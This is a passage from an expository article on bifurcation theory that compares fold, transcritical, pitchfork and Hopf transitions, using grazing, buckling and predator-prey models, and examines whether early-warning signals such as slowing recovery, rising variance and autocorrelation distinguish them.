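# Which bifurcations give warning: fold, Hopf, transcritical and pitchfork transitions compared

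## Four ways in which a steady state can lose its stability

A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions alters the number or stability of a system's steady states. A lake, a population or a loaded beam can stay close to one state for years while some outside condition gradually changes. Once that condition passes a particular value, the state either disappears or becomes unstable. Crawford (1991), in *Introduction to bifurcation theory*, traces the subject back to work by Leonhard Euler in 1744. He traces its modern form to Henri Poincaré, who studied what kinds of behaviour a differential equation allows rather than its exact solutions.

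Four common kinds of bifurcation are the fold (also called the saddle-node), the transcritical, the pitchfork and the Hopf. They differ in what the system can settle into once the old state has gone. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, treats bifurcations as the natural starting point for a theory of events that people would like to predict, including the spread of deserts, asthma attacks, epileptic seizures, financial crises and abrupt changes of climate.

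### A pasture under slowly rising grazing pressure

In *Stability of Grazing Systems*, Noy-Meir (1975) modelled a fenced pasture with a fixed number of sheep, where plant biomass changes at a rate equal to growth minus consumption. Growth is slow when there is little leaf to catch the light, fastest at intermediate biomass, and zero when the sward is so dense and shaded that upkeep uses all it produces. Consumption rises with the available forage and levels off once the sheep are full.

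The pasture is at an equilibrium when growth equals consumption, so the biomass stays constant. The equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. Grazing pressure is the control parameter, the condition whose slow change moves the system towards or away from a bifurcation.

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, used a version of this model with definite numbers. With V for biomass and c for the maximum grazing rate, it reads

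dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − cV²/(V² + 1).

An ungrazed pasture settles at V = 10. At c = 2 there are three equilibria with plants on the ground: a stable one at 7.32, an unstable one at 2 and another stable one at 0.68. A pasture that starts anywhere above 2 grows or shrinks towards 7.32, and one that starts below 2 ends up nearly bare. (Completely bare ground is an equilibrium too, but an unstable one, since a few seedlings are enough to leave it.)

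Suppose a dry week pushes the biomass slightly below its stable value. While the gap u is small, it changes in proportion to its size, u′ = λu, so it follows u(0)e^(λt). The number λ is an eigenvalue. For a system with one variable, it is the slope of the right-hand side of the system's equation at the equilibrium. A system with several variables has several eigenvalues, and its stability depends on the one with the largest real part, which textbooks and papers such as *Tools for Nonlinear Analysis* call the leading eigenvalue. The equilibrium is stable while that real part is negative, and its absolute value is then the recovery rate, the rate at which the slowest-fading disturbance dies out.

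For the upper equilibrium of the pasture the equation gives these values:

| Grazing rate c | Stable biomass V | Recovery rate | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2.6 | 5.00 | 0.038 | 26 |

Over this range the biomass falls by less than half, while recovery becomes twenty times slower. As a bifurcation approaches, the recovery rate falls towards zero, which is called critical slowing down. Kéfi and colleagues illustrate it with a ball in a valley, an image Noy-Meir had also used. The bottom of the valley is the stable state. As grazing increases, the valley becomes flatter, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a nudge. Random knocks also move it further, which is why ecologists look for early-warning signals in the size and persistence of fluctuations.

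### The fold

At c = 2.6 the unstable equilibrium has risen to 4.56, just below the stable one at 5.00. At c ≈ 2.604 the two meet at a biomass of about 4.78 and disappear. The only remaining equilibrium with plants is near 0.44, and the pasture collapses to it.

Every fold looks alike close to the meeting point, whatever the system. Mathematicians therefore study it through a normal form, the simplest equation that reproduces a given type of bifurcation near the point where it happens. For the fold this is

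x′ = −y − x².

Here x is the biomass, measured from the meeting point, and y is the grazing pressure, measured from its critical value, both in convenient units. Setting x′ to zero gives x = ±√(−y), so there are two equilibria when y is negative, one when y = 0 and none when y is positive. The slope of the right-hand side is −2x. It equals −2√(−y) at the upper equilibrium, which is therefore stable, and +2√(−y) at the lower one, which is therefore unstable. When y is positive, x′ is negative everywhere and x falls without limit. In a real pasture, the fall ends at a distant equilibrium that the normal form leaves out.

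A bifurcation diagram plots the equilibria against the control parameter, by convention with solid lines for stable equilibria and dashed lines for unstable ones. With y on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis, the fold is a sideways parabola that opens to the left from its tip at the origin. The upper arm is solid and the lower arm is dashed. There are no equilibria where y is positive.

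In the pasture, too, the recovery rate falls roughly as the square root of the distance to the fold. Between c = 2.5 and c = 2.6, the distance shrinks about 24-fold and the recovery rate about fivefold, which is close to the square root of 24.

How often real pastures behave this way is less certain. The most direct evidence Noy-Meir found was a grazing experiment by F. H. W. Morley, which tested three stocking rates under continuous and rotational grazing, with three replicates of each combination. Under continuous grazing at moderate and high stocking, the winter weights of sheep on supposedly identical plots fell into two separate groups instead of scattering around an average. This would be expected near a threshold, where small differences in plant growth decide which state a plot ends up in. Noy-Meir called each piece of evidence rather meagre but judged that together they pointed to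 sudden collapse in some pastures and ranges, while allowing that changes in plant species could produce the same pattern. The collapse does not depend on sheep becoming full. Rietkerk and Van de Koppel (1997) later explained it through the relation between plants and soil, in a model where consumption rises in proportion to forage.

### The transcritical bifurcation

Without any such effect of the soil, proportional consumption changes the outcome. If the animals never become full and eat a fixed fraction c of the plants per unit of time, the pasture equation becomes

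dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − cV.

Noy-Meir found that in this case the biomass declines gradually as stocking rises, until at a critical density it reaches zero. Writing x = V/10 and y = 1 − c turns the equation, with no approximation at all, into the normal form of the transcritical bifurcation:

x′ = yx − x².

The parameter y is now the per-head growth rate of a very small population, its gains minus its losses. The equilibria are x = 0 and x = y. The slope of the right-hand side is y − 2x, which equals y at the first equilibrium and −y at the second. When y is positive, the empty state is unstable and the population settles at x = y. When y is negative, the empty state is stable and x = y is unstable. In the diagram, a horizontal and a diagonal line cross at the origin and exchange stability there. The diagonal is solid on the right and dashed on the left, and the horizontal line is the reverse.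 The lower left part of the diagram has no meaning for a population, since there cannot be fewer than zero plants.

The transcritical bifurcation is common in biology. The textbook chapter *Bifurcations* explains that models of living things usually have a trivial equilibrium, where nothing exists, which swaps stability with an equilibrium where something does. Any population that can no longer replace itself passes through such a point on its way to extinction. In *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, Drake and Griffen (2010) induced this transition in replicate laboratory populations of the water flea *Daphnia magna*. They cut the food supply of some populations until deaths exceeded births, and held conditions constant for the rest. Signs of slowing down appeared in the deteriorating populations as early as 110 days, about eight generations, before the transition,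 and did not appear in the others.

### The pitchfork

The pitchfork needs a different example, because a pasture has no symmetry between more grass and less. A straight, perfectly even column under a load is symmetric, because nothing favours buckling to the left over buckling to the right. *Introduction to Dynamical Systems* (Hunter, 2011) covers the buckling of a rod in the same chapter as the pitchfork.

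A stripped-down column shows how it works. Stand a rigid rod of length L on a hinge, add a spring of stiffness k that resists tilting, and put a weight P on top. At a tilt of θ the weight pushes the rod over with a turning force PL sin θ, and the spring pushes it back with kθ. If friction dominates the motion, then in suitable units of time

θ′ = PL sin θ − kθ ≈ (PL − k)θ − (PL/6)θ³.

Apart from the scale of θ, this is the pitchfork's normal form,

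x′ = yx + sx³,

with y = PL − k and s = −1. The upright position x = 0 is always an equilibrium, and its eigenvalue is y. It is stable while the spring outweighs the load and unstable afterwards. The other equilibria satisfy x² = −y/s, and what they do depends on the sign of s.

With s = −1, the two nonzero steady states lie at x = ±√y and exist only when y is positive. Their eigenvalue is −2y, so they are stable. In this case, called the supercritical pitchfork, two new stable states grow smoothly out of the old state as it loses its stability. The diagram looks like a fork on its side, with a solid handle on the left, two solid outer prongs on the right and a dashed middle prong. The growth is steep at first. In the rod-and-spring column, a load one per cent above the critical value produces a tilt of about 14 degrees, and a load ten per cent above it produces about 43 degrees.

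With s = +1 the pitchfork is subcritical. The outer equilibria, at x = ±√(−y), exist only when y is negative, and they are unstable. In the diagram they form dashed prongs that open to the left, on either side of the solid line at x = 0. If a push carries the system past a prong, it does not return to x = 0. The prongs approach the line as y rises towards zero, so a smaller push is enough. Once y is above zero, no stable state remains nearby, and the system jumps.

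The eigenvalue of x = 0 is y in both cases. The cubic term determines whether x grows smoothly or jumps, but it does not affect the recovery rate before the bifurcation.

### The Hopf bifurcation

So far the number of animals has been fixed. On open range, herbivores breed when forage is plentiful and starve when it is scarce. Noy-Meir noted that plant and animal populations can then rise and fall in lasting cycles. A Hopf bifurcation is the point at which such cycles begin or end.

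A Hopf bifurcation takes at least two variables, and so at least two eigenvalues, which can form a complex pair a ± bi, where i is the square root of −1. The real part a determines whether a disturbance fades or grows, and the imaginary part b determines how fast the system circles the equilibrium as it does. The course chapter *Hopf bifurcation in a predator-prey model* shows this in the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model, where the prey population can grow to a ceiling K, the control parameter, and each predator eats more as prey become denser, up to a limit. With the chapter's parameter values, predators die out at K = 0.08 and coexist steadily with their prey at 0.15. The two populations return to equilibrium through fading oscillations at 0.25 and cycle permanently at 0.3.

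The chapter's formulas also give the thresholds. Predators can establish themselves once K passes 0.1, where a transcritical bifurcation occurs, and the Hopf bifurcation follows at K ≈ 0.267. Just below the Hopf bifurcation, at K = 0.25, the eigenvalues are about −0.01 ± 0.11i. A disturbance then oscillates with a period of about 58 time units and takes 100 time units to shrink to 37% of its initial size, so an observer would see the populations rise and fall before they settle.

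The normal form is simplest in polar coordinates, with r for the distance from the equilibrium and θ for the angle around it:

r′ = yr + lr³, θ′ = 1.

The equation for r is the same as in the pitchfork, except that r is a distance and cannot be negative. Because the angle advances steadily, a nonzero equilibrium of r is a closed loop, or limit cycle, which the system circles forever. The eigenvalues at r = 0 are y ± i, so the equilibrium there is stable while y is negative.

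If l is negative, the bifurcation is supercritical, and a stable cycle of radius √(−y/l) grows from zero size as y becomes positive. In a three-dimensional plot of the two variables against y, the cycles form a bowl that opens to the right around a dashed axis. If l is positive, the bifurcation is subcritical, and the bowl consists of unstable cycles and opens to the left. As y rises to zero, these cycles shrink around the stable equilibrium until it loses its stability and the system spirals away.

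In *Crossing the Hopf Bifurcation in a Live Predator-Prey System* (2000), Fussmann, Ellner and colleagues produced the transition with living organisms. They grew microscopic animals called rotifers on green algae in glass vessels with a continuous flow of nutrients, and varied the dilution rate, the fraction of the volume that fresh medium replaces each day. Both populations held steady at very low and very high rates and cycled in between. The lower boundary lay between 0.32 and 0.64 per day, and the upper at about 1.16 per day. When the researchers lowered the rate from 1.15 to 0.95 partway through one trial, a steady culture began to oscillate. Their model predicted the correct order of events, but it placed both boundaries at slightly lower rates than they observed and gave cycles that were too short.

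In their review *Early warning signals*, Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) call a Hopf bifurcation "subcritical" when its cycles grow smoothly from zero size. The standard term is "supercritical", as in Kuehn and in Fussmann and colleagues. A reader who relies on the review's label will therefore apply its description of the gentle transition to the abrupt one.

The normal forms also differ in how the recovery rate falls. For the transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations, the rate is proportional to the distance from the bifurcation, and for the fold it is proportional to the square root of that distance. Kuehn gives a "recovery exponent" of 1 for the first three and 1/2 for the fold, and says that people who apply the theory often ignore the difference. When the control parameter has moved 99% of the way from y = −1 to zero, a system approaching a fold still recovers at a tenth of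 its original rate, while one approaching any of the other three recovers at a hundredth.

### Which of the four need special circumstances

Kuehn states that the fold and the Hopf are the only generic bifurcations of equilibria when one parameter varies. A bifurcation is generic, roughly, if it survives any small change to the equations.

A system with one variable x and one parameter y can be written x′ = f(x, y). At a bifurcation, f must be zero because the point is an equilibrium, and its slope in x must be zero because the eigenvalue vanishes there. These two equations in two unknowns typically have isolated solutions, and a slight change to f moves a solution without destroying it. A fold requires only these two conditions, provided certain other quantities are not zero. A transcritical bifurcation also requires the slope of f in y to be zero. A pitchfork requires all three conditions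 and a zero second derivative in x, as the lecture notes *Classifications of bifurcations* set out. Three or four equations in two unknowns normally have no solution, unless something about the system makes the extra ones hold automatically.

Symmetry guarantees the two extra conditions for the pitchfork. If left and right are interchangeable, f can contain only odd powers of x, so both conditions hold at x = 0 whatever the load. For the transcritical bifurcation, the guarantee comes from an equilibrium that persists on both sides of the bifurcation. A population of zero, for example, stays at zero under good conditions and bad, so f is zero all along the line x = 0 and has no slope in the y direction there. The Hopf bifurcation requires no such special structure. Its single condition is that the real part of a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches zero, which one parameter can bring about.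 Neither eigenvalue is itself zero, so the equilibrium continues to exist. A system with only one variable cannot have a complex pair, so the fold is its only generic case, as Kuehn (2018) points out in a companion paper with the same main title.

Adding a small constant h to the normal forms shows what happens when the special circumstance holds only approximately. In a column, h represents slight crookedness. The supercritical pitchfork then splits into a continuous curve, along which the column leans increasingly to its weaker side, and a separate pair of equilibria on the other side that appears at a fold. In the subcritical pitchfork, the stable state ends in a fold before y reaches zero, so a crooked structure fails at a lower load than a perfect one.

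For a population, the equation becomes x′ = h + yx − x². A positive h could represent seed blowing in from neighbouring land. The two equilibria then never meet, so there is no bifurcation. As conditions worsen, the population shrinks smoothly to a remnant sustained by the incoming seed. A negative h could represent a harvest that takes the same amount however small the population is. The population then meets a fold at y = 2√(−h), while its own growth rate is still positive. With h = −0.01, the fold is at y = 0.2 and x = 0.1, and the population collapses from there, whereas without the harvest it would have declined gradually to zero.

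## Which of the four lead to a sudden jump

A system jumps when it loses its stable state and no other stable state is nearby. Noy-Meir's pasture does this at its fold, and removing a few sheep afterwards does not bring the grass back. The nearly bare state remains stable until c drops to about 1.79, where it meets the unstable equilibrium in a second fold and the biomass jumps from 1.1 to 7.7. This dependence on the system's past state is called hysteresis. Kéfi and colleagues call both the collapse and the recovery catastrophic. The word comes from the mathematician René Thom's catastrophe theory and refers to how abrupt a response is.

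A pasture of this kind jumps only if the ceiling on growth is high enough. The lecture notes *Bifurcations* analyse the same equation as a model of the spruce budworm, a forest insect. The two folds exist only if the ceiling, which is 10 in the pasture, exceeds 3√3 (about 5.196) times the biomass at which consumption reaches half its maximum. At exactly that value, the folds merge at a point called a cusp. Kéfi and colleagues also ran the pasture model with a ceiling of 5.2, where the biomass drops steeply but continuously, and with a ceiling of 2, where it declines gently throughout.

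### Safe, explosive and dangerous

*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2010) classifies the bifurcations that a system typically undergoes when a single parameter varies. It sorts them by what happens to the attractor, the state or cycle the system settles into.

At a safe bifurcation, a new attractor grows continuously out of the old one, so the system does not jump, and reversing the parameter takes it back along the same path. The supercritical Hopf is an example. Boettiger and colleagues point out that an observer might notice little at such a point, because noise pushes the system around an equilibrium just before it and around a very small cycle in the same place just after it.

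Folds and subcritical bifurcations are dangerous, meaning that the attractor vanishes and the system moves quickly to a different one, which may be of any type. They always produce hysteresis, and it can be hard to predict which new attractor the system will reach. Thompson and Sieber are concerned with the climate. If warming carries part of it past a dangerous bifurcation, lowering carbon dioxide to its earlier concentration may not restore the earlier state.

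Explosive bifurcations are rarer. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes them as points after which the system ranges much more widely but still returns close to its old state. An example in *RG Flows and Dynamical Systems* (2021) fits that description: a state moves around a circle at the speed θ′ = μ + cos θ. While μ lies between −1 and 1, the circle holds one stable and one unstable equilibrium. They meet in a fold at μ = 1 and disappear above it. The state then keeps circling, slowing down each time it passes the place where they met. If μ falls below 1 again, the state settles at the stable equilibrium. A fold is therefore not dangerous in every system, because the route away from the lost equilibrium may lead back to where it was.

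The supercritical pitchfork fits the scheme less neatly. Its new states grow smoothly and the process is reversible. But a safe bifurcation in this scheme has a single outcome even with small noise, whereas a perfectly symmetric column can buckle to either side. The transcritical bifurcation is not generic and has no obvious place in the scheme.

### From slow motion to fast motion

Kuehn does find a place for it. His definition of a critical transition starts from the difference in speed between a system and its surroundings. It treats the control parameter as a second, very slow variable:

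x′ = f(x, y), y′ = εg(x, y),

where ε is a small positive number. When ε is close to zero, the system moves in two distinct ways. On a line of stable equilibria it creeps along as y changes, and anywhere else it moves fast. A bifurcation point is a critical transition if the system can creep up to it along stable equilibria and then leave it along a fast path.

Kuehn's longer paper shows that a critical transition cannot occur if the state at the bifurcation point is stable when the parameter is held exactly at its critical value. Setting the parameter y to zero in the normal forms is therefore enough to tell which of the four bifurcations lead to a sudden jump.

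| Bifurcation | Normal form at y = 0 | Effect of a small push | Critical transition for Kuehn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | x′ = −x² | Returns if upward, escapes if downward | Yes |
| Transcritical | x′ = −x² | Returns if upward, escapes if downward | Yes |
| Supercritical pitchfork | x′ = −x³ | Returns | No |
| Subcritical pitchfork | x′ = x³ | Escapes | Yes |
| Supercritical Hopf | r′ = −r³ | Spirals back | No |
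| Subcritical Hopf | r′ = r³ | Spirals away | Yes |

The fold and the transcritical have the same equation at this one value of y. After 10 units of time, a system that starts at x = 0.1 has only fallen to 0.05, while one that starts at x = −0.1 has gone to minus infinity.

Once y passes a fold, there is no equilibrium nearby and the system has to leave, whereas past a transcritical bifurcation it may settle on a stable equilibrium next to the old one. Kuehn expresses this difference through the distances from the bifurcation point to the nearest and farthest attractors the system can reach. In the normal forms of the fold and of the subcritical pitchfork and Hopf, both distances are infinite, which represents some remote state that the normal form leaves out. For the transcritical, the nearest distance is zero and the farthest is infinite.

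### Why ecologists call the transcritical non-catastrophic

Kéfi and colleagues list the transcritical bifurcation among the non-catastrophic transitions. Boettiger and colleagues do too, although they describe it as a degenerate case of the fold. They say that a population's extinction through this bifurcation is important but non-catastrophic, and that people could probably watch it happen.

As conditions worsen, a population that follows the transcritical normal form shrinks continuously to zero, and if conditions improve again, a few newcomers are enough to restore it. The system can run away only from values below x = 0, which a population cannot have. The lecture notes *Bifurcations* describe a simple laser that behaves the same way. Below a critical pump strength it works as a lamp, and above it the number of photons in the laser light grows smoothly from zero, because that number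 cannot be negative either.

A voltage, or a difference between two temperatures, can be positive or negative. If such a quantity obeys the normal form at y = −0.01, the unstable equilibrium lies at x = −0.01, and a push of −0.02 sends the system past it to a distant state. Kuehn's verdict is correct for these systems, but the ecologists' is correct for populations, because a population can't be negative and the half of the diagram below x = 0 doesn't apply to it.

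The terms used for these transitions don't reliably indicate whether there is a sudden jump, so readers have to check which kind of bifurcation an author means. According to *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019), ecologists use "regime shift" for a safe or explosive bifurcation and "critical transition" for a dangerous one. But Boettiger and colleagues introduce regime shifts as rapid changes and later allow that some are slow, and Kuehn includes the transcritical bifurcation among his critical transitions. Kuehn notes that his definition is related to the older idea of a "hard" or "catastrophic" loss of stability, but not identical to it.

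### What a small imperfection changes

A population can count on the gentle ending only if zero is exactly an equilibrium. Kamps (2016), in *Exercise Sheet 3*, gives students the equation

x′ = h + yx − x²

under the name "imperfect transcritical bifurcation". Its equilibria are x = (y ± √(y² + 4h))/2, and the recovery rate at the upper, stable one is √(y² + 4h).

When h is above zero, the recovery rate never falls below 2√h. If incoming seed adds h = 0.01, recovery is slowest at y = 0, where the population is 0.1 and the recovery rate is 0.2. Recovery slows as y approaches zero and speeds up again beyond it, without any bifurcation.

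When h is below zero, there are folds at y = 2√(−h) and y = −2√(−h), with no equilibria between them. A harvested population can reach only the upper fold, because the lower one lies at a negative x. A quantity that can take either sign jumps at the upper fold as y falls and at the lower fold as y rises.

The jump can be large. In an example from the lecture notes *Bifurcations*, a population with limited growth is harvested at a constant rate. As that rate rises, the population declines steadily to half its unharvested size and then collapses. *The saddle-node-transcritical bifurcation in a population model with constant rate harvesting* (2010) finds both fold and transcritical bifurcations in a model of interacting species with a constant term that can represent harvesting or migration.

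For the supercritical pitchfork the imperfect equation is

x′ = h + yx − x³.

A column that leans slightly to the right, with h = 0.01, follows a smooth path and has a tilt of x = 0.22 when y reaches zero. Its recovery rate is lowest a little earlier, at y = −0.055, where it is still 0.11. The separate fold on the left is at y = 1.89h^(2/3) = 0.088, but the column never reaches the states that begin there as the load increases.

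A push can still move the column over to the left once the load is above that value. If the load then decreases, the left-hand state disappears at y = 0.088 and the column swings back to the right. The sideways force h can also vary instead of the load. At a fixed y above zero, a column leaning left withstands a push to the right until h reaches 2(y/3)^1.5, or 0.38 for y = 1, and then snaps across. It snaps back only when the push is equally strong in the opposite direction. The same equation therefore gives a smooth response to a rising load and a sudden jump when the sideways force varies.

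In a subcritical pitchfork, the same imperfection of 0.01 brings the jump forward to y = −0.088.

### First-order and continuous transitions

Physicists know the imperfect pitchfork from magnets. There x is the magnetisation, h is an external magnetic field, and y increases as the magnet cools. The magnetisation is an order parameter, a quantity that is near zero before a transition and clearly non-zero after it. In the theory of Lev Landau, which the lecture notes *Bifurcations* set out, the free energy near the transition is

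f = f₀ + ½am² + ¼bm⁴ − hm,

where m is the magnetisation, b is positive, and a changes sign at the critical temperature. The magnetisation moves towards lower free energy, so its rate of change is proportional to h − am − bm³. Without an external field this is a supercritical pitchfork with y = −a.

Physicists call such a transition continuous, or second-order. In the usual definition, given by Chaddah in *Metastabilities across disorder-broadened first-order transitions*, the first derivatives of the free energy are discontinuous at a first-order transition, while only higher derivatives are discontinuous at a second-order one. In Landau's theory, the lowest free energy is f₀ on one side of the transition and f₀ − a²/4b on the other. At a = 0 the two expressions have the same value and slope, and differ only in curvature.

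Freezing is a first-order transition. Water and ice both correspond to local minima of the free energy, and at the freezing point, called the Maxwell point, the minima are equally deep. Liquid water does not lose its stability there, so very clean water can stay liquid below 0 °C. In this metastable state it withstands small disturbances, but noise can carry it over the barrier to ice. Chaddah notes that such a state can persist until its minimum disappears, at a limit physicists call the spinodal, which corresponds to the fold. A first-order transition is therefore related to a fold but is not the same thing, since the system reaches the Maxwell point first.

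Fernández and Fort (2009), in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, compare shifts in ecosystems with the change of water from liquid to vapour. Weissmann and Shnerb (2015), in *Predicting catastrophic shifts*, give numbers for vegetation that spreads over land. The biomass density b at each place changes at the rate

D∇²b − αb + βb² − γb³.

The first term describes plants spreading into neighbouring places, α is the stress from drought or grazing, the β term makes plants grow better where they are already dense, and the γ term limits their density. With β = 40 and γ = 1.6, the fold is at α = β²/(4γ) = 250 and the Maxwell point is at α = 2β²/(9γ) ≈ 222.22.

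Between these two values, uniform vegetation is still stable, but a large enough patch of bare soil spreads through it. A small patch closes because its border is long relative to its area and plants spread in across the border. The collapse therefore requires a disturbance that clears one sufficiently large patch. In a landscape with frequent disturbances, Weissmann and Shnerb expect it close to the Maxwell point, and they conclude that indicators based on slow recovery will fail there. This is slightly too strong as a claim about recovery itself, because their equation gives a recovery rate at the Maxwell point of 22% of the rate without stress. Recovery has slowed considerably, but its rate is still far from zero and does not identify this value of α as the critical one.

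Without the spread term, the equation is one that the lecture notes *Bifurcations* use for harvested animals, with α as the harvesting rate. The rate that gives the largest yield is also 2β²/9γ, so if the population can spread over a landscape, a manager who maximises the yield holds it exactly at the Maxwell point.

Measurements do not always show which kind of transition has taken place. Chaddah imagines a large container divided into many small ones, each filled with a brine that freezes at a different temperature. Each compartment freezes abruptly, but the average over the whole container changes in many small steps, and with enough compartments it looks smooth. He cites an experiment by Soibel and colleagues in which the arrangement of magnetic vortices in a superconductor melted abruptly at each spot, although the sample as a whole changed gradually. Hysteresis is not conclusive evidence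 of a first-order transition either, because in some superconductors the magnetic field inside lags behind the applied field, which produces hysteresis even where the transition at each point is second-order.

### Jumps that come early and jumps that come late

Noise can trigger a jump before the fold even in a system with no spatial extent. Near a fold, the equation can be written as x′ = m − x², where m is the remaining distance to the fold. The system behaves like a ball in the landscape U = −mx + x³/3, with the bottom of the valley at x = √m and the top of the barrier at x = −√m. The barrier rises (4/3)m^1.5 above the valley.

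The recovery rate is 2√m, so the barrier is proportional to the cube of the recovery rate. When recovery has slowed to half its earlier rate, the barrier has shrunk to an eighth of its earlier size.

Thompson and Sieber simulated this equation with random disturbances while m drifted slowly towards zero. In units that set the strength of the noise to one, and with m falling by 0.001 per unit of time, the probability that a system had escaped rose from nearly zero at m = 2 to nearly one at m = 1. The recovery rate falls only from 2.8 to 2 over that range, so most of these systems jumped while they were still recovering quickly, well before the fold at m = 0. When the drift is slower, systems typically escape farther from the fold, because they spend longer at each value of m and noise has more time to push them over the barrier.

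When there is very little noise, a slow sweep instead delays the jump. At a pitchfork, transcritical or Hopf bifurcation, the old equilibrium still exists after it becomes unstable, and a system that sits almost exactly on it takes a long time to leave. If y rises from −0.5 at a speed of 0.01 per unit of time, a small disturbance shrinks to about four millionths of its original size by y = 0, then grows, but does not regain its original size until y = 0.5. Kuehn simulated a subcritical Hopf bifurcation with this speed and starting value, and the system stayed close to the equilibrium for some time after the equilibrium became unstable. He points out that someone who knows the speed, the starting value and the type of bifurcation could use this theory to predict when the system will leave.

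The delay in leaving the old state can make a safe bifurcation look like a jump. In the supercritical pitchfork, the new stable states are at x = ±0.71 when y reaches 0.5, and a system that leaves zero at that moment reaches one of them within a small part of the sweep. Noise shortens the delay because it keeps the disturbance from becoming so small.

At a fold the delay is much shorter, because no equilibrium is left for the system to stay near. Kuehn says the delay is proportional to ε^(2/3), so a sweep that is a thousand times slower overshoots the fold by a hundredth as much. At the other three bifurcations, without noise, the length of the delay depends on where the sweep began, and slowing the sweep does not remove it.

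A fast sweep can even cause a jump where there is no bifurcation. An example from Ashwin and colleagues is x′ = (x + λ)² − μ, with μ fixed and positive. Each fixed value of λ gives a stable equilibrium with a recovery rate of 2√μ, and changing λ only shifts its position. But if λ increases at a rate greater than μ, x cannot keep up with the moving equilibrium and escapes.

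## The view that all four give the same warning

The recovery rate falls to zero as a system approaches any of the four bifurcations, although what happens afterwards depends on the type. Some ecologists and mathematicians therefore conclude that all four give the same warning. A system that takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances is losing stability, and an observer can tell this without knowing which bifurcation lies ahead.

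Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, explain why in an appendix and credit the general proof to C. Wissel (1984). An equilibrium that is stable before a bifurcation loses its stability there. At the bifurcation it neither attracts nor repels nearby states, so the recovery rate is zero. Before the bifurcation the rate is positive, and if the equations are continuous it cannot jump to zero, so it has to decline gradually.

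This argument does not depend on where the system goes after the bifurcation. Van Nes and Scheffer note that slower recovery does not necessarily mean that a switch to another state is coming, because Hopf, pitchfork and non-catastrophic transcritical bifurcations produce it too. Of the six ecological models they analysed, three have a fold and three have a transcritical bifurcation. The argument covers only local bifurcations (those that change the eigenvalues of an equilibrium), which include all four of the common kinds.

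A system can still recover when its recovery rate is zero. At a supercritical pitchfork, where the equation is x′ = −x³, a disturbance of 0.1 takes 150 units of time to halve and another 600 to halve again. The recovery rate is zero because it describes exponential return, and the return at the bifurcation is slower than any exponential.

### From slow recovery to larger and longer fluctuations

The direct test of how fast a system recovers is to push it slightly and time its return, but this is rarely practical for a lake or a fishery. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) point out in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that natural disturbances constantly affect almost every real system, and that slower recovery should show in the resulting fluctuations.

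Let u be the deviation from the equilibrium and k the recovery rate. Without disturbances, a small deviation follows u′ = −ku. Now add white noise of strength s, a stream of random pushes that are independent of one another:

du = −ku dt + s dW,

where dW is a random number with mean zero and variance dt. During a short time dt, recovery multiplies u by 1 − k dt, and therefore u² by about 1 − 2k dt. The pushes add s² dt to the average of u². The variance stops changing when the loss equals the gain, which gives

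variance = s²/(2k).

For the autocorrelation, take two measurements separated by a time Δt. By the second measurement, the first deviation has shrunk by a factor of e^(−kΔt). The pushes in between are unrelated to the first deviation and average out to zero, so

autocorrelation = e^(−kΔt).

As the recovery rate k falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches one. In the pasture model with a fold bifurcation, recovery becomes twenty times slower as the grazing rate c rises from 1 to 2.6. With constant noise and one measurement per unit of time, the variance then becomes about twenty times larger and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.46 to 0.96. Far from a bifurcation k hardly changes, so Kuehn expects no significant trend in the variance there.

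Scheffer and colleagues derive the same two signals from a system that receives one random shock per interval instead of a continuous stream. If a is the autocorrelation and σ the standard deviation of the shocks, the variance is σ²/(1 − a²), which also grows without limit as a approaches one.

They illustrate the result with a simulated harvested population that follows the pasture equation. Nearer the fold, the standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.091 and the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90. These figures confirm the direction of both signals but are a poor test of their size. The caption gives harvest rates of 1 and 2.6, but the plotted populations lie near 7.7 and 5.85, which the equation produces at rates of about 1.8 and 2.5. Between those two rates, the standard deviation should rise by a factor of 1.7 according to the formula, but the reported values differ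 by a factor of almost six.

When a system's conditions are changing, Scheffer and colleagues first subtract the slow trend from the record. They then calculate the standard deviation and autocorrelation of what remains in a moving window, and take a rise in both as the warning.

### How fast the signals grow for each type

Let m be the distance of the control parameter from the bifurcation, in the units of the normal form. The recovery rate is 2√m for the fold and m for the other three.

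Suppose the noise has strength s = 0.0001, m falls from 1 to 0.01, and someone measures the system once per unit of time.

| | Fold | Transcritical or pitchfork |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 2 → 0.2 | 1 → 0.01 |
| Variance | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ → 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ → 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.14 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.99 |

The variance rises tenfold before the fold and a hundredfold before the transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations. Near a Hopf bifurcation, with equal noise in both variables, the variance of each also rises a hundredfold, but the autocorrelation depends partly on how far the oscillation moves through its cycle between measurements. If the noise instead arrives as one shock of constant size per unit of time, the variance rises only threefold before the fold and 44-fold before the transcritical or pitchfork.

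Kuehn concludes from such differences that early-warning signals should make it possible to distinguish a fold from a transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation. But an observer rarely knows m. A tenfold rise in variance fits both a fold for which m has fallen from 1 to 0.01 and a transcritical bifurcation for which m has fallen from 1 to 0.1.

Values of m also can't be compared between real systems, because each system has its own units. The grazing rate is the amount of biomass eaten per unit of time in the pasture with a fold, but the fraction of the plants eaten per unit of time in the pasture with a transcritical bifurcation. A distance of 0.1 means different things in the two. The unit of time is just as arbitrary. Measuring ten times as often would raise the autocorrelation from the table's 0.82 to 0.98 at the same point before the fold.

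The case for a common warning is even stronger for a record taken while the control parameter is constant. Measure x from the stable equilibrium, so that u is the deviation as before. The fold's normal form becomes

u′ = −2√m u − u²,

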